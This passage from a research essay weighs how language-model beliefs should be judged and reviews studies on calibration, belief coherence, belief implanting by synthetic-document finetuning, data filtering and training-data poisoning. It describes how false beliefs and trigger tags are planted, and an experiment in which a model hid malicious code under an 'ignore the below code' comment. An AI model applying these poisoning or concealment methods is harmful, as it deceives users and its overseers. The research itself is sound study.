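The term (*c* − *e*)² measures how far the credence is from what the evidence supports, which is the error under the evidence standard. The term (*e* − *v*)² measures how misleading the evidence was, which does not depend on the model's credence. The last term is negative when the credence differs from the evidence in the direction of the truth, and positive when it differs in the opposite direction.

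Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in a false claim that its documents support to degree 0.8. Its score is 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.64 − 0.48. The model was too cautious given its documents, which adds 0.09, but its caution happened to move it towards the truth, so the last term subtracts 0.48. If it had followed its documents, it would have scored 0.64, which is worse.

If the claim had been true, the sum would have been 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.12. Suppose the model holds many such claims at 0.5 and 80% of them are true, as the evidence suggests. The last term is 0.12 for 80% of the claims and −0.48 for the other 20%, so it averages zero. The model's average score of 0.25 consists of 0.16 for the limits of the evidence and 0.09 for the model's failure to follow it.

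This gives a partial answer to Herrmann and Levinstein. If two models learned from the same honest data, the 0.16 is the same for both, so any difference between their average Brier scores comes from how well each followed the evidence. A tester can therefore rank the two models without knowing *e*. She must assume, though, that among claims with the same support, a model's departures from the evidence are unrelated to which claims are true. A model with a search tool she had forgotten about would break this assumption, because its departures would tend towards the truth. So if the last term stays negative on average in data she has reason to think honest, that suggests she has left out some of the model's evidence.

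Systematic deception also breaks the assumption. If a share *t* of the claims supported to degree *e* are true, and the model holds them all at *c*, the last term averages 2(*c* − *e*)(*e* − *t*). This is why the perverse model scored so well when its documents were wrong about everything, but partial deception is enough. If half of the claims supported to degree 0.8 are true, a model that follows the documents scores 0.34, and a model with any credence between 0.2 and 0.8 scores better. A developer who chose between these models by their Brier scores would then pick one that ignores its documents.

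### Checking answers against each other

On the Bayesian account, evidential support obeys the laws of probability, so credences that break those laws can't all match the evidence. A tester can detect this kind of mismatch without examining the evidence. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to the claim that a bridge opened in 1974 and 0.6 to the claim that it opened in some other year. These credences add up to 1.3, but the degrees of support for the two claims must add up to 1. The credences must therefore differ from the degrees of support by at least 0.3 in total, and the squares of the two differences must add up to at least 0.3²/2 = 0.045.

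*Beyond Calibration* (2026) sets out consistency checks for questions with three possible answers, A, B and C, exactly one of which is right. The tester, who doesn't need to know the right answer, asks the model separately whether each answer is right, whether it is not right, and whether one of the other two is right. The probabilities the model gives the three answers should add up to 1, as should those it gives an answer and its negation, and "not A" should get the same probability as "B or C".

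Current models often fail these checks across separate conversations but mostly pass them within one. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books, sets of bets that are fair by a model's own stated probabilities but certain to lose it money. They built 30 scenarios from forecasting questions and tried them on three models. When they asked each question in a new chat, they found Dutch books in more than half the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability law. When they asked them all in a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

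Filbry and colleagues take this to mean that the models can apply the laws of probability but have no lasting set of credences to apply them to. A model that can see its last answer was 0.7 can work out that the next should be 0.3, whether or not 0.7 was a good answer, so the separate chats are a better test of what it learned from training. The results from probes look even worse. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checked probe-based estimates against four inequalities at once, and at most 0.206% of the pairs it tested satisfied them all. But the tolerance was one part in a hundred million, so many of the failures could have been slight.

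A model's credences must also change coherently. Its own probabilities imply how far a new piece of evidence should move it, and *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) compares these implied changes with the actual ones. In one example, a speaker says that he prefers reading social observers, which should shift a model towards expecting him to name Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare as his favourite author. The correlation between implied and actual changes rose steadily with model size, but every model moved too little. In a Qwen model with 14.8 billion parameters, actual changes grew only about half as fast as implied ones. The paper covers only pretrained models of up to about that size, and its example concerns what a speaker will say next, so the results tell us more about how models respond to evidence about what text comes next than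 to evidence about facts.

A model can become more coherent without any new evidence. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), Betz and Richardson trained small models from scratch on an artificial language for ranking 200 objects. Even models trained only on consistent texts ended up with incoherent credences. They became more coherent when they trained further on texts they had generated themselves, which contained no new information about the ranking. A coherent model's credences may still differ greatly from what its documents support.

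### Predictable changes of mind

Another test is to track a model's credence over time. A rational believer's expected change in credence is zero, because if she expected to become more confident on average, she would already have reason to be more confident now. Suppose one document has left her with a credence of 0.8 in the answer 1974, and she is about to read a second, independent document that is also right 80% of the time. It will agree with the first with probability 0.68, raising her credence to 0.94, and disagree with probability 0.32, lowering it to 0.5. Her credence is more likely to rise than to fall, but the fall would be larger, so the average is still 0.8. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

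He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for this with a regression. If *b* is a model's credence before some reasoning and Δ*b* is the change that follows, they fit

$$\Delta b = \beta_1 b + \beta_0 + \epsilon$$

and use the slope β₁ as the score. A rational believer scores zero. A positive score means that high credences tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which they call belief entrenchment, while a negative score means that the model overreacts to what it learns.

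A second model estimated the credences of six models by reading their reasoning about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum, and decisions about conference papers. When the models reasoned step by step, 51 of 54 set-ups gave a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.1, the change in credence is 0.05 higher for a model that starts at 0.8 than for one that starts at 0.3. In forecasting, scores further from zero went with worse Brier scores, so the test seems to measure something that matters for accuracy. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now old.

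*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite fault in newer models on a different task. Five frontier models chose batches of experiments in areas such as protein engineering, and saw the results of each batch before choosing the next. They overreacted to new data at every stage. These results needn't conflict with the earlier ones, because He and colleagues mainly studied models reasoning without new information. A model could become more committed to its opinion while reasoning alone and still give it up too quickly when it sees new data.

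Akke and colleagues also found a flaw in the test. Suppose a model's credence stays at 0.6, but the judge misreads it as 0.7. The next reading will probably be lower, and this apparent rise and fall makes a perfectly rational model look as if it overreacts. When they simulated such a model, it scored −0.035, and their correction brought the score to 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Random misreading pushes the score down, so it doesn't explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found.

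Passing this test proves little on its own, because a model that never changes its mind scores zero whatever it reads. A rational model can also fail, because the expected change is zero only according to the believer's own probabilities. If a deceiver wrote all the documents, the second is sure to agree with the first, and the believer's credence in 1974 will rise from 0.8 to 0.94. If this happens with every claim, high credences rise and low ones fall, so a careful reader of forged documents looks entrenched on this test.

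*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) avoids the problem of deceptive evidence by giving a model only its own earlier answers. Those answers contain no outside information, so they shouldn't shift the model's probabilities in any predictable direction. On multiple-choice questions, the models' probabilities did drift at first, but they settled after enough repetitions. The paper also reports that fine-tuning can lessen the early drift without reducing accuracy.

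### Putting the evidence in the prompt

A model can pass all these tests without using its evidence. To check whether it used the evidence, the tester needs to know what the evidence supports, which is easiest if she writes the evidence herself and puts it in the prompt.

Filbry and colleagues measured fit to the evidence using invented worlds. Each world has eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, all with made-up names, so nothing a model learned in training can help it. The prompt gives the prior, the rules for how likely each result is for each class, and the results so far. A program can calculate *e* exactly from this information. All the models strayed far from *e* after a few experiments when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, the newer open models came close to *e*, and most of their remaining mistakes were in arithmetic.

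In a harder version, the right answer required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for one but couldn't run it, so it made up the output. When Filbry and colleagues gave it a Python environment, it wrote a suitable simulation and came close to *e*. Testers can therefore measure fit to the evidence quite precisely when a prompt states everything relevant, and good models can do very well, but real documents seldom state how likely they are to be wrong.

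Telling a model how reliable a source is doesn't always lead it to weigh the source's evidence correctly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma model and a Qwen model multiple-choice questions, along with another predictor's answer, and told them how often that predictor was right. At 25%, the predictor was no better than chance, so its answer should have made no difference. At 0%, its answer should have counted against the option it named. Both models still shifted substantially towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They also shifted further when told the predictor was right 1% of the time than when told 5%.

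Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, varied the quality of the evidence in more ways. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science, trivia and arithmetic questions, accompanied by explanations that they had shortened, contradicted or swapped. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

| Text in the prompt | Average stated confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
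| Original explanation | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| About half of the original | 0.948 | 82% |
| Original plus sentences that contradict it | 0.977 | 90.5% |
| Contradicting sentences only | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Explanation of some other question | 0.861 | 70% |
| Right answer, reached by a guess or vague memory | 0.902 | 88% |

Sensibly, good explanations raised confidence, and half an explanation raised it less. A guess that happened to be right made GPT-4o more accurate without making it more confident, which also seems reasonable. But an explanation of some other question lowered confidence more than contradicting sentences did, when it should have had no effect. Adding contradictions to a good explanation also made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues suggest that the models used what they already knew to filter out the false sentences. If so, the prompt was only part of their evidence, and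 a tester who treated it as all of it would get *e* wrong, a problem that the invented proteins avoid.

In one of their more alarming results, GPT-3.5's average confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.93 when it saw wrong solutions to arithmetic problems, while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. By the truth standard this is terrible. But the confidence is in whichever answer the model gave, and if that was the answer in the wrong solution, the model may have been following the evidence in front of it. The averages don't show whether it gave that answer.

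Kim and colleagues' other test is more informative because it only requires knowing which of two levels of support is stronger, which is usually obvious. They compared reputable sources with anonymous posts, detailed evidence with vague evidence, recent findings with older ones, and controlled experiments with a witness's observations. Both models' stated confidence was higher when the evidence was stronger, although their accuracy didn't always improve. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models preferred more credible sources when documents in the prompt disagreed, and that a fine-tuning method could train them to disregard repetition while keeping that preference.

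It is unclear how much of this carries over to pretraining. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a test of media literacy for language models, notes that a model in training often doesn't see several documents at once, let alone several on the same subject. The model therefore has few chances to compare an encyclopedia directly with a joke website.

### Training on right and wrong answers

To test how a model handles its training data, a researcher can write the data and train a model from scratch. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, generated 5,000 mathematical problems, such as factoring and solving equations, and put each one in the training text twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then took the probability *p* that the trained model gave to the correct solution and the probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ that it gave to the possible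 wrong ones, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total:

$$s = \frac{p}{p + q_1 + q_2 + \dots + q_n}$$

A model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training text scores 50%, provided the score counts all wrong solutions together. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct solution and spreads the other 50% evenly over ten possible errors. The correct solution is ten times as likely as any single error, so comparing it with only one error would make the model appear to prefer the truth strongly when it has no preference. In Krestnikov's largest model of this kind, with 86 million parameters, the correct solution had a share of 77.6% when compared only with the error in the training text and 59.0% when compared with all possible errors.

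The 59.0% figure was for random errors, and a second corpus gave nearly the same result. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on the main corpus, although the measure is biased against small models, which give some probability to solutions that never appeared. When the errors instead came from applying one false rule to every problem of a type, the preference disappeared at every size. After adjusting for solution length, the correct share was between 46.7% and 49.3%.

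Krestnikov then made the errors predictable in a subtler way. He added an offset to the correct product, using the last digit of a number in the problem to choose the offset from a fixed table of ten, a pattern that a model can learn. At 474 million parameters, the correct share was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% for random errors, and the same contrast appeared in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. The drop below 50% doesn't show that the models preferred the false system, because it could mean that they were less sure of the correct solution. The correct solution still got 65.1% against the particular error that the pattern produced.

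The paper's title suggests that models favour truth because it is easier to compress, but Krestnikov now treats this as motivation, not a finding. In an earlier version, he claimed that more complicated false systems lose more support, but he withdrew the claim when he found that the effect came from comparing the correct solution with one error at a time.

### Does matching frequencies count as following the evidence?

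Half the solutions to each problem are correct, so a score of 50% is exactly right for predicting the next solution in the text, but it may be far too low for judging which answer is correct. When errors are random, the correct solutions all follow the same rules and the errors rarely agree, just as independent writers would rarely give the same wrong year for the bridge. A reader who noticed this would be very confident in the solutions that follow the rules. So a score of 59% is better than the 50% a model would get by copying frequencies, but still far below what the corpus supports.

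With the consistent false rule, however, half the text follows one orderly system and half follows another, so a model that has read nothing else has no clear reason to favour either. A share near 50% is then roughly what the evidence supports on either question, so the model's lack of preference for the truth isn't a failure to follow the evidence.

Mathematics complicates this, because an ideal Bayesian is certain of every mathematical truth, whatever she has read. But Krestnikov got a similar result with ordinary facts. He altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing terms consistently, such as "France" with "Japan", then trained models on an equal mixture of true and altered text. The models favoured the true paragraph in 46 to 49% of pairs. Logic alone can't establish that Paris is in France, so a near-even split seems reasonable here.

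Models don't copy frequencies exactly. When Krestnikov's training text contained four solutions with random errors for every correct one, a model that copied frequencies would have given the correct solution a 20% probability, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36%. When the errors instead followed a consistent false rule, models favored the more common solution. They preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the text, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

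Siding with the majority is reasonable if its sources are independent. Suppose seven documents say that a bridge opened in 1974 and three say 1979, and that each document has an 80% chance of being right. A model that copies frequencies has a credence of 0.7 in 1974. If all ten writers worked independently, the calculation used earlier for the bridge gives an *e* of 0.996. If six of the seven writers who say 1974 copied the seventh, and the three who say 1979 worked independently, *e* is only 0.06. If all ten worked independently but each had only a 55% chance of being right, *e* is about 0.69, which is close to the frequency. Matching frequencies is a good way to predict text, but the resulting credence matches the evidence about the world only by coincidence.

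### Learning which sources to trust

To do better than counting, a model has to learn which sources deserve belief. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that fine-tuning can teach a model something like this. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases ("xyz" is Cleopatra, for example) and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers (xyz was a queen, for example), and definitions with the second never did.

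They then trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags but no questions. When they asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on definitions with the reliable tag. It had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well, so the difference was in how it used them. The effect was small but statistically significant over 20 repetitions. It first became noticeable at one billion parameters, tended to grow with model size, and was stronger when the tags were more dependable.

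When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this, and it means that "trust" slightly overstates what the model had learned. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that the model infers from facts in its earlier training data that a source is reliable. That would be close to weighing evidence, but a model could also have acquired a habit of using text with a certain tag without inferring anything about its source.

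Fine-tuning can make a model believe a claim even when the training documents explicitly say it is false. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, fine-tuned models on documents that describe an invented event, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, and repeatedly warn that the story is false. This training raised the average rate of belief in such claims from 2.5% to 88.6% in a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. The models recognised that the claims were false when given the same documents in a prompt. We don't need an exact *e* to conclude that the fine-tuned models fail the evidence standard, because documents that repeatedly call a story false are no reason to believe it.

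A warning's effect depends on its form. In a small follow-up experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that a flat statement that the document was false had little effect on what the model believed after fine-tuning. Belief fell significantly when the text was attributed to a known fiction author or included a statement that a credible expert had rejected the claim. This may be because the model had already learned in pretraining how to treat fiction authors and experts, just as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model learned in its first round of training how to treat the tags. It may not have learned how to treat a bare "this is false" in the same way.

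## How should beliefs from curated and synthetic data be judged?

Herrmann and Levinstein preferred the truth standard but made an exception for models trained on specially curated or synthetic data. *Curated data* is training data that someone has selected, filtered or written for a purpose. Researchers have since trained models that fit this exception closely, some on thousands of documents that assume a falsehood and others on text from which they had removed a whole subject. In both cases, the researchers know much more than usual about what evidence the model received.

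### Writing the evidence

*Synthetic document finetuning* is further training of a model on machine-written documents that take a chosen claim for granted. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. They start with a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true and reduce it to a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of online document that might mention it, plans several of each kind, writes them, and revises them for realism and consistency. The researchers then train a second model on these documents as if they were more pretraining text.

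Most of their experiments used 40,000 documents and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, though they also tried open models and several from OpenAI. The false claims had three levels of plausibility. The most plausible described events after the model's knowledge cutoff, so nothing in its earlier training data contradicted them. The next group misreported events before the cutoff, for instance by saying that a judge had upheld Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, when she had struck it down. The least plausible, which they call egregious falsehoods, included claims that cakes bake best at 450°F, that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square, and that the answers to sums depend on where you do them.

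They tested belief in four ways. Two were multiple-choice tests, one of which made the model pick between the true and the false version of a claim. Another asked an open question, and a second model judged which version the answer agreed with. The hardest test described both versions in full and asked the model which was more likely. By these measures, the models came to believe all but the most implausible claims, and scores on the hardest test fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication, estimates from the published charts that Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored between about 0.45 and 0.8 on the four tests for egregious claims after training on about 30,000 documents.

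A model could pass one test and fail another. After training on the gravity documents, Haiku used the cube law to solve a physics problem, but rejected it when shown descriptions of both laws. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to believe that human reviewers skip any code below a comment such as "ignore the below code", then instructed it to hide malicious code. The model sometimes added the comment, although it scored near zero on the hardest test for that claim.

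Passing all four tests may not show belief either. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* reports that a model scored 100% on all of them when it was simply told to pretend that a false claim about honey was true. Presumably the instruction didn't change what the model believed about honey.

### How deep the implants go

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used tests that are harder to pass by pretending. They implanted 24 false claims into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including a new group of subtle falsehoods, such as the claim that Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air. They looked for three signs of a deep belief. A deep belief should affect reasoning about other things, so a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should take this into account when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget. The belief should survive challenges,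 including a four-turn debate with a model that argues against it. The model's activations should also represent it the same way as things learned in ordinary pretraining.

They compared training on synthetic documents with two other methods. One put the claim in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 versions. The other, AlphaEdit, directly changes selected weights to replace one association with another, such as 350°F with 450°F for baking cakes. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one consequence of a claim without the rest. Prompted models used the claim in related reasoning but often abandoned it in debate. Models trained on synthetic documents used the claim and defended it, though under scrutiny they tended to abandon beliefs that contradicted basic world knowledge. More thinking time made little difference. A reasoning model from Alibaba changed its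 position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases, even when instructed to think critically.

Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend. It did well on simple questions but badly when told to scrutinise its own reasoning, which suggests that the fine-tuned models were doing more than pretending. However, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* found no such drop under similar pressure, so this test doesn't always distinguish pretence from belief.

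Evidence from inside the models is also mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most implanted claims as true, whether the claims came from documents or from a prompt. Slocum and colleagues then put 20 false and 20 true claims into one 8-billion-parameter model and trained probes to detect the false ones, always testing on a subject the probe hadn't seen. These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but only two of the five false events before the cutoff and none of those after it. Detecting a false claim this way doesn't necessarily show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes may have responded to that difference.

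Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a method that estimates which words an activation points towards, and counted words such as "false" and "mistaken". These words were prominent when a fine-tuned model processed false claims it hadn't been trained on, but not when it processed the false claim implanted by fine-tuning. This is decent evidence that the model wasn't internally representing the implanted claim as false while repeating it.

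Other implants have had shallower effects. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the attitude a model expressed when asked directly, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on practical tasks. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The documents did not prevent the wider misbehaviour that learning to reward hack can cause. Both studies implanted attitudes more than plain facts, which may be why their results look worse than those of Slocum and colleagues.

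### Do neighbouring beliefs follow?

When a coherent believer accepts a new claim, her credence in its consequences changes too, by an amount that depends on her earlier credences. If *R* is the implanted claim and *B* a consequence, her credence in *B* is

$$P(B) = P(B \mid R)\,P(R) + P(B \mid \text{not } R)\,(1 - P(R))$$

If the documents bear on *B* only by way of *R*, the two conditional credences stay the same, so

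$$\Delta P(B) = \left[P(B \mid R) - P(B \mid \text{not } R)\right] \Delta P(R)$$

Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to school science lessons changing if astronomers have found a new dwarf planet, and 0.4 if they haven't. Raising its credence in the discovery from 0.2 to 0.8 should raise its credence that lessons will change by (0.7 − 0.4) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18.

One researcher implanted three of Wang and colleagues' egregious claims into Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and used probes to estimate credences before and after. For each claim, the researcher also wrote 20 statements that it should make more likely. The last column gives the average change in those statements:

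| Implanted claim | Model | Change in the claim | Change in its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes bake best at 450°F | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| The answers to sums depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 |

The smaller model's credence in the consequences rose every time. The larger model's rose only for the claim about sums. Its credence in the cake claim rose by 0.38, but its credence in that claim's consequences barely changed. That is hard to reconcile with coherence, unless the larger model treated the cake claim as having almost no bearing on those consequences. But the smaller model's credences in unrelated statements shifted too, so it wasn't simply more rational.

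The samples are small, and a probe can be inaccurate on a model whose activations have changed. After the training on falsehoods, the probe separated obvious truths from obvious falsehoods less well. In the 8B model, the gap between their average credences fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematical reasoning also reduced it, to 0.75, so the falsehoods may not be the cause. Sutradhar and Roger found that another 8-billion-parameter model became worse at telling real things from invented ones after training on documents about a single false claim. Those documents give the model no reason to become unsure whether unrelated things exist, so it fails by both the evidence standard and the truth standard.

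### Is the model weighing its evidence?

It is harder to make a model believe that gravity follows an inverse-cube law than to make it believe a false news story. An evidentialist would approve, since the model's training data includes a great deal of physics. If a set of synthetic documents multiplies the odds of any claim by 1,000, a claim with a prior probability of 0.1 rises to 0.99, but a claim with a prior of one in a million rises only to 0.001. Slocum and colleagues found a roughly similar pattern. On most of their measures, the probability a model gave to the false answer before training on such documents accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the false belief was implanted.

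But a factor of 1,000 is very small for 40,000 documents. If each document independently multiplied the odds by only 1.01, all 40,000 together would multiply the odds by a 173-digit number, which would overcome almost any doubt about gravity. Resistance is therefore reasonable only if the model treats the documents as close to a single source, which they were, since they all came from one description. Additional documents should then do little to strengthen the model's belief. Yet belief in egregious claims kept growing as Slocum and colleagues increased the number of documents from 500 to 40,000.

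They also compared varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of one text. A reader who weighs evidence should give 40,000 paraphrases little more weight than the original. But when the model was asked about the claim directly, the paraphrases worked about as well as the varied documents. Variety helped only when the model had to use the claim in other reasoning.

In one experiment, each document began with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. Such a document provides no evidence for its claim, however plausible the claim is. But the disclaimers reduced belief only in egregious claims and had little or no effect on the others. As in *Negation Neglect*, the models easily recognised the problem when they read the documents in a prompt, so either they didn't assess the documents during training or doing so made little difference.

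It also made no difference whether the documents cited famous institutions, invented ones or none at all. The models may still have taken sources into account, because enough agreeing documents can outweigh doubts about each source. Models can learn which sources to trust when the training data shows which are reliable. In *Taken out of context* (2023), two invented news outlets gave conflicting descriptions of chatbots, and the fine-tuning data also contained unsourced descriptions that matched one outlet more often than the other. The models learned to follow the more reliable outlet. The documents in *Believe It or Not* contained no such track record. Ordinary pretraining text usually doesn't come with information about its source either, as *The SMeL Test* points out, so models mostly have to tell sources apart by superficial features of style.

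A good track record in the training data can also lead a model to trust an unreliable source. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on thousands of mostly false claims, each placed in a special tag before documents that assumed it was true. They then put new false claims in the tag. After training on 10,000 claims, the model accepted the new ones in 86% of its answers to simple questions, without mentioning the tag as its source. The tag had reliably predicted what the documents after it would assume, even though most of the claims in it were false.

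One result supports the idea that models weigh evidence. When Slocum and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000, plausible claims took hold just as well, but belief in one egregious claim was 50% rather than 80%. The model may have treated repeated documents as weaker evidence than new ones, or it may just have had less left to learn from them.

Habit seems a better explanation than weighing evidence. Earlier training gave the model a strong disposition to continue physics texts with the square law, and new training has to overcome it. That would explain why implausible claims need more documents, and why Haiku used the cube law in one prompt and rejected it in another. Describing the two laws side by side adds no evidence about gravity, so a model that had already weighed its earlier physics training against the new documents should have given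 the same answer both times. The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because strong habits often come from plentiful evidence, but only habit readily explains the results with disclaimers and paraphrases.

### Removing the evidence

Developers can also shape a model's beliefs by leaving documents out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted open models that lack knowledge relevant to biological weapons. They used a list of keywords to find documents on the topic and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter dropped every document it flagged, about 8% of the pretraining set. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects. On the filtered topic, they did no better than chance when they had to assess each possible answer separately. They also resisted relearning the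 topic through about 300 million tokens of further training.

By the evidence standard, a model should give each of four possible answers a credence of 0.25 if nothing favours any of them. But a model could hold every guess at 0.9 and still be right a quarter of the time, as expected by chance. Its average Brier score on its guesses would be 0.61, worse than the 0.19 of a model that holds them at 0.25. The tests in *Deep Ignorance* measured how often the models were right, so they show that the models were ignorant but not that they were suitably unsure.

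Some guesses are reasonable, because a question can contain evidence about its answer. On the original multiple-choice test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. If a model has learned that correct answers tend to be longer, its evidence supports a credence of about 0.46 in the longest one. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to measure knowledge of biology, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

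Removing documents can also make a false belief reasonable. Suppose a model has a prior of 0.5 that a laboratory had an accident, and that an accident would have had a 95% chance of being mentioned in its data. If no document mentions one, the model's credence should fall to about 0.05. But if a filter would have removed any mention, the lack of mentions is not evidence either way, and someone who knows about the filter should stay at 0.5. A model with no sign of the filter could therefore reasonably be fairly sure that no accident happened, even if one did.

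Filtering removes evidence but leaves the model able to use it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about scientific abstracts on the topic, and the filtered models answered them well when the abstract was in the prompt. Models that had undergone *circuit breaking*, which trains a model to scramble its own activations on dangerous subjects, did badly even with the abstract in the prompt. This helps prevent misuse, but it is a clear failure by the evidence standard. A July 2026 entry on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes another approach, which confines such knowledge to modules that developers can switch off. With the module off, the model is like someone who has forgotten both a fact and where she read it, so its ignorance is presumably as reasonable as a filtered model's.

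O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing knowledge with errors by having a language model rewrite scientific papers to make them wrong, then adding the results to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that errors introduced one document at a time did not form a coherent false belief. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that implanting false beliefs works best when the documents agree with one another. When the errors don't agree, the training data also provides little support for any one of them.

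### Applying the three standards

Judging by truth and judging by training data give the most different results for plausible beliefs implanted through training. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught a model about real events after its cutoff roughly as well as real articles did. One model could therefore learn about a real event in the same way that another learns about an invented one, from equally convincing documents.

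| The model's credence | Truth standard | Evidence standard | Process reliabilism |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in an invented event after the cutoff | Bad | Good, if the model had no sign that the documents were planted | Bad if the process is implanting falsehoods, but possibly good if it is synthetic training in general |
| High in a real event learned from synthetic documents | Good | Good, on the same condition | Good, if such documents are mostly true |
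| High in cubic gravity | Bad | Bad, because the older data strongly supports the square law | Bad, because comparing the two laws would have led the model to drop the belief |
| Equal across the possible answers on a filtered topic | Middling | Good | No belief to assess |
| High in a guess on a filtered topic | Usually bad | Bad | Bad |

The truth standard also ranks a model that never read about a subject and has no opinion above one that believes a falsehood about it. For a false claim, a credence of 0.25 has a Brier score of 0.06 and a credence of 0.9 has a score of 0.81, where lower is better. Under the evidence standard, the second model can do as well as the first if the falsehood was plausible and it learned it from convincing documents.

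Even so, a model that believes in the invented event may deserve less credit than it receives in the table. Other models believed plausible claims about as strongly when every document carried a warning that it was false as they did without the warnings. If this model would have done the same, it resembles Kornblith's Alfred, because its credence fits its documents but is not well-founded. A tester can check this by removing the documents' support for the event, for instance by adding a disclaimer to each one, then training copies of the model on them to see whether the credence falls.

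## How should beliefs learned from poisoned data be judged?

*Data poisoning* means planting content in training data to change what a model says or does. Wang and colleagues planted false claims in their own models, but they themselves supplied nearly all the later text about those claims. A poisoner usually can't do that. Her documents are mixed with honest ones on the same subject, so the data as a whole may still support the truth.

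Suppose a model's data contains three planted documents that date our bridge to 1974 and ten genuine, independent records that date it to 1979. As before, assume that these are the only two possible years and that each document is right 80% of the time. A reader who mistook the planted documents for three independent sources would still get odds of 4⁷, or 16,384 to 1, in favor of 1979. A model that answers 1974 has therefore given the planted documents too much weight. If the data contained no genuine records, the same three documents would support 1974, and a model that believed them would only be following misleading evidence.

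With two honest records, it is harder to say what went wrong. If the three planted documents look independent, they outweigh the records and the odds are 4 to 1 for 1974. If identical phrasing shows that one person wrote all three, they count as one document and the odds are 4 to 1 for 1979. Whether the model was misled or careless depends on what signs of a common author its training data contained.

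### Mixing true and false versions

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) studied such mixtures in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired each of 52 facts with a plausible falsehood, such as 78 instead of 79 for the atomic number of gold, and expressed both versions in many styles, from encyclopedia entries to forum posts. They then trained the models further on only these statements, varying the share that were false.

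| False share of the text | Answers giving the false version | Average score gap in the 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% | +3 to +4 |
| 50% | 27–33% | −1.5 |
| 90% | Above 55% | −4.5 |
| 100% | Above 55% | −7.3 |

The score gap is the network's raw score for the first token of the true answer minus its raw score for the first token of the false one. A gap of *d* means the odds are $e^d$ to 1 in favor of the true token over the false one, so a gap of −1.5 means odds of about 4.5 to 1 in favor of the false token.

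The share of ambiguous answers mostly stayed between 25 and 35% throughout. Churina and colleagues conclude that poisoning replaces one fact with another rather than just making the model unsure. This seems to fail the evidence standard, since an even mixture of true and false reports seems to call for a credence near 0.5.

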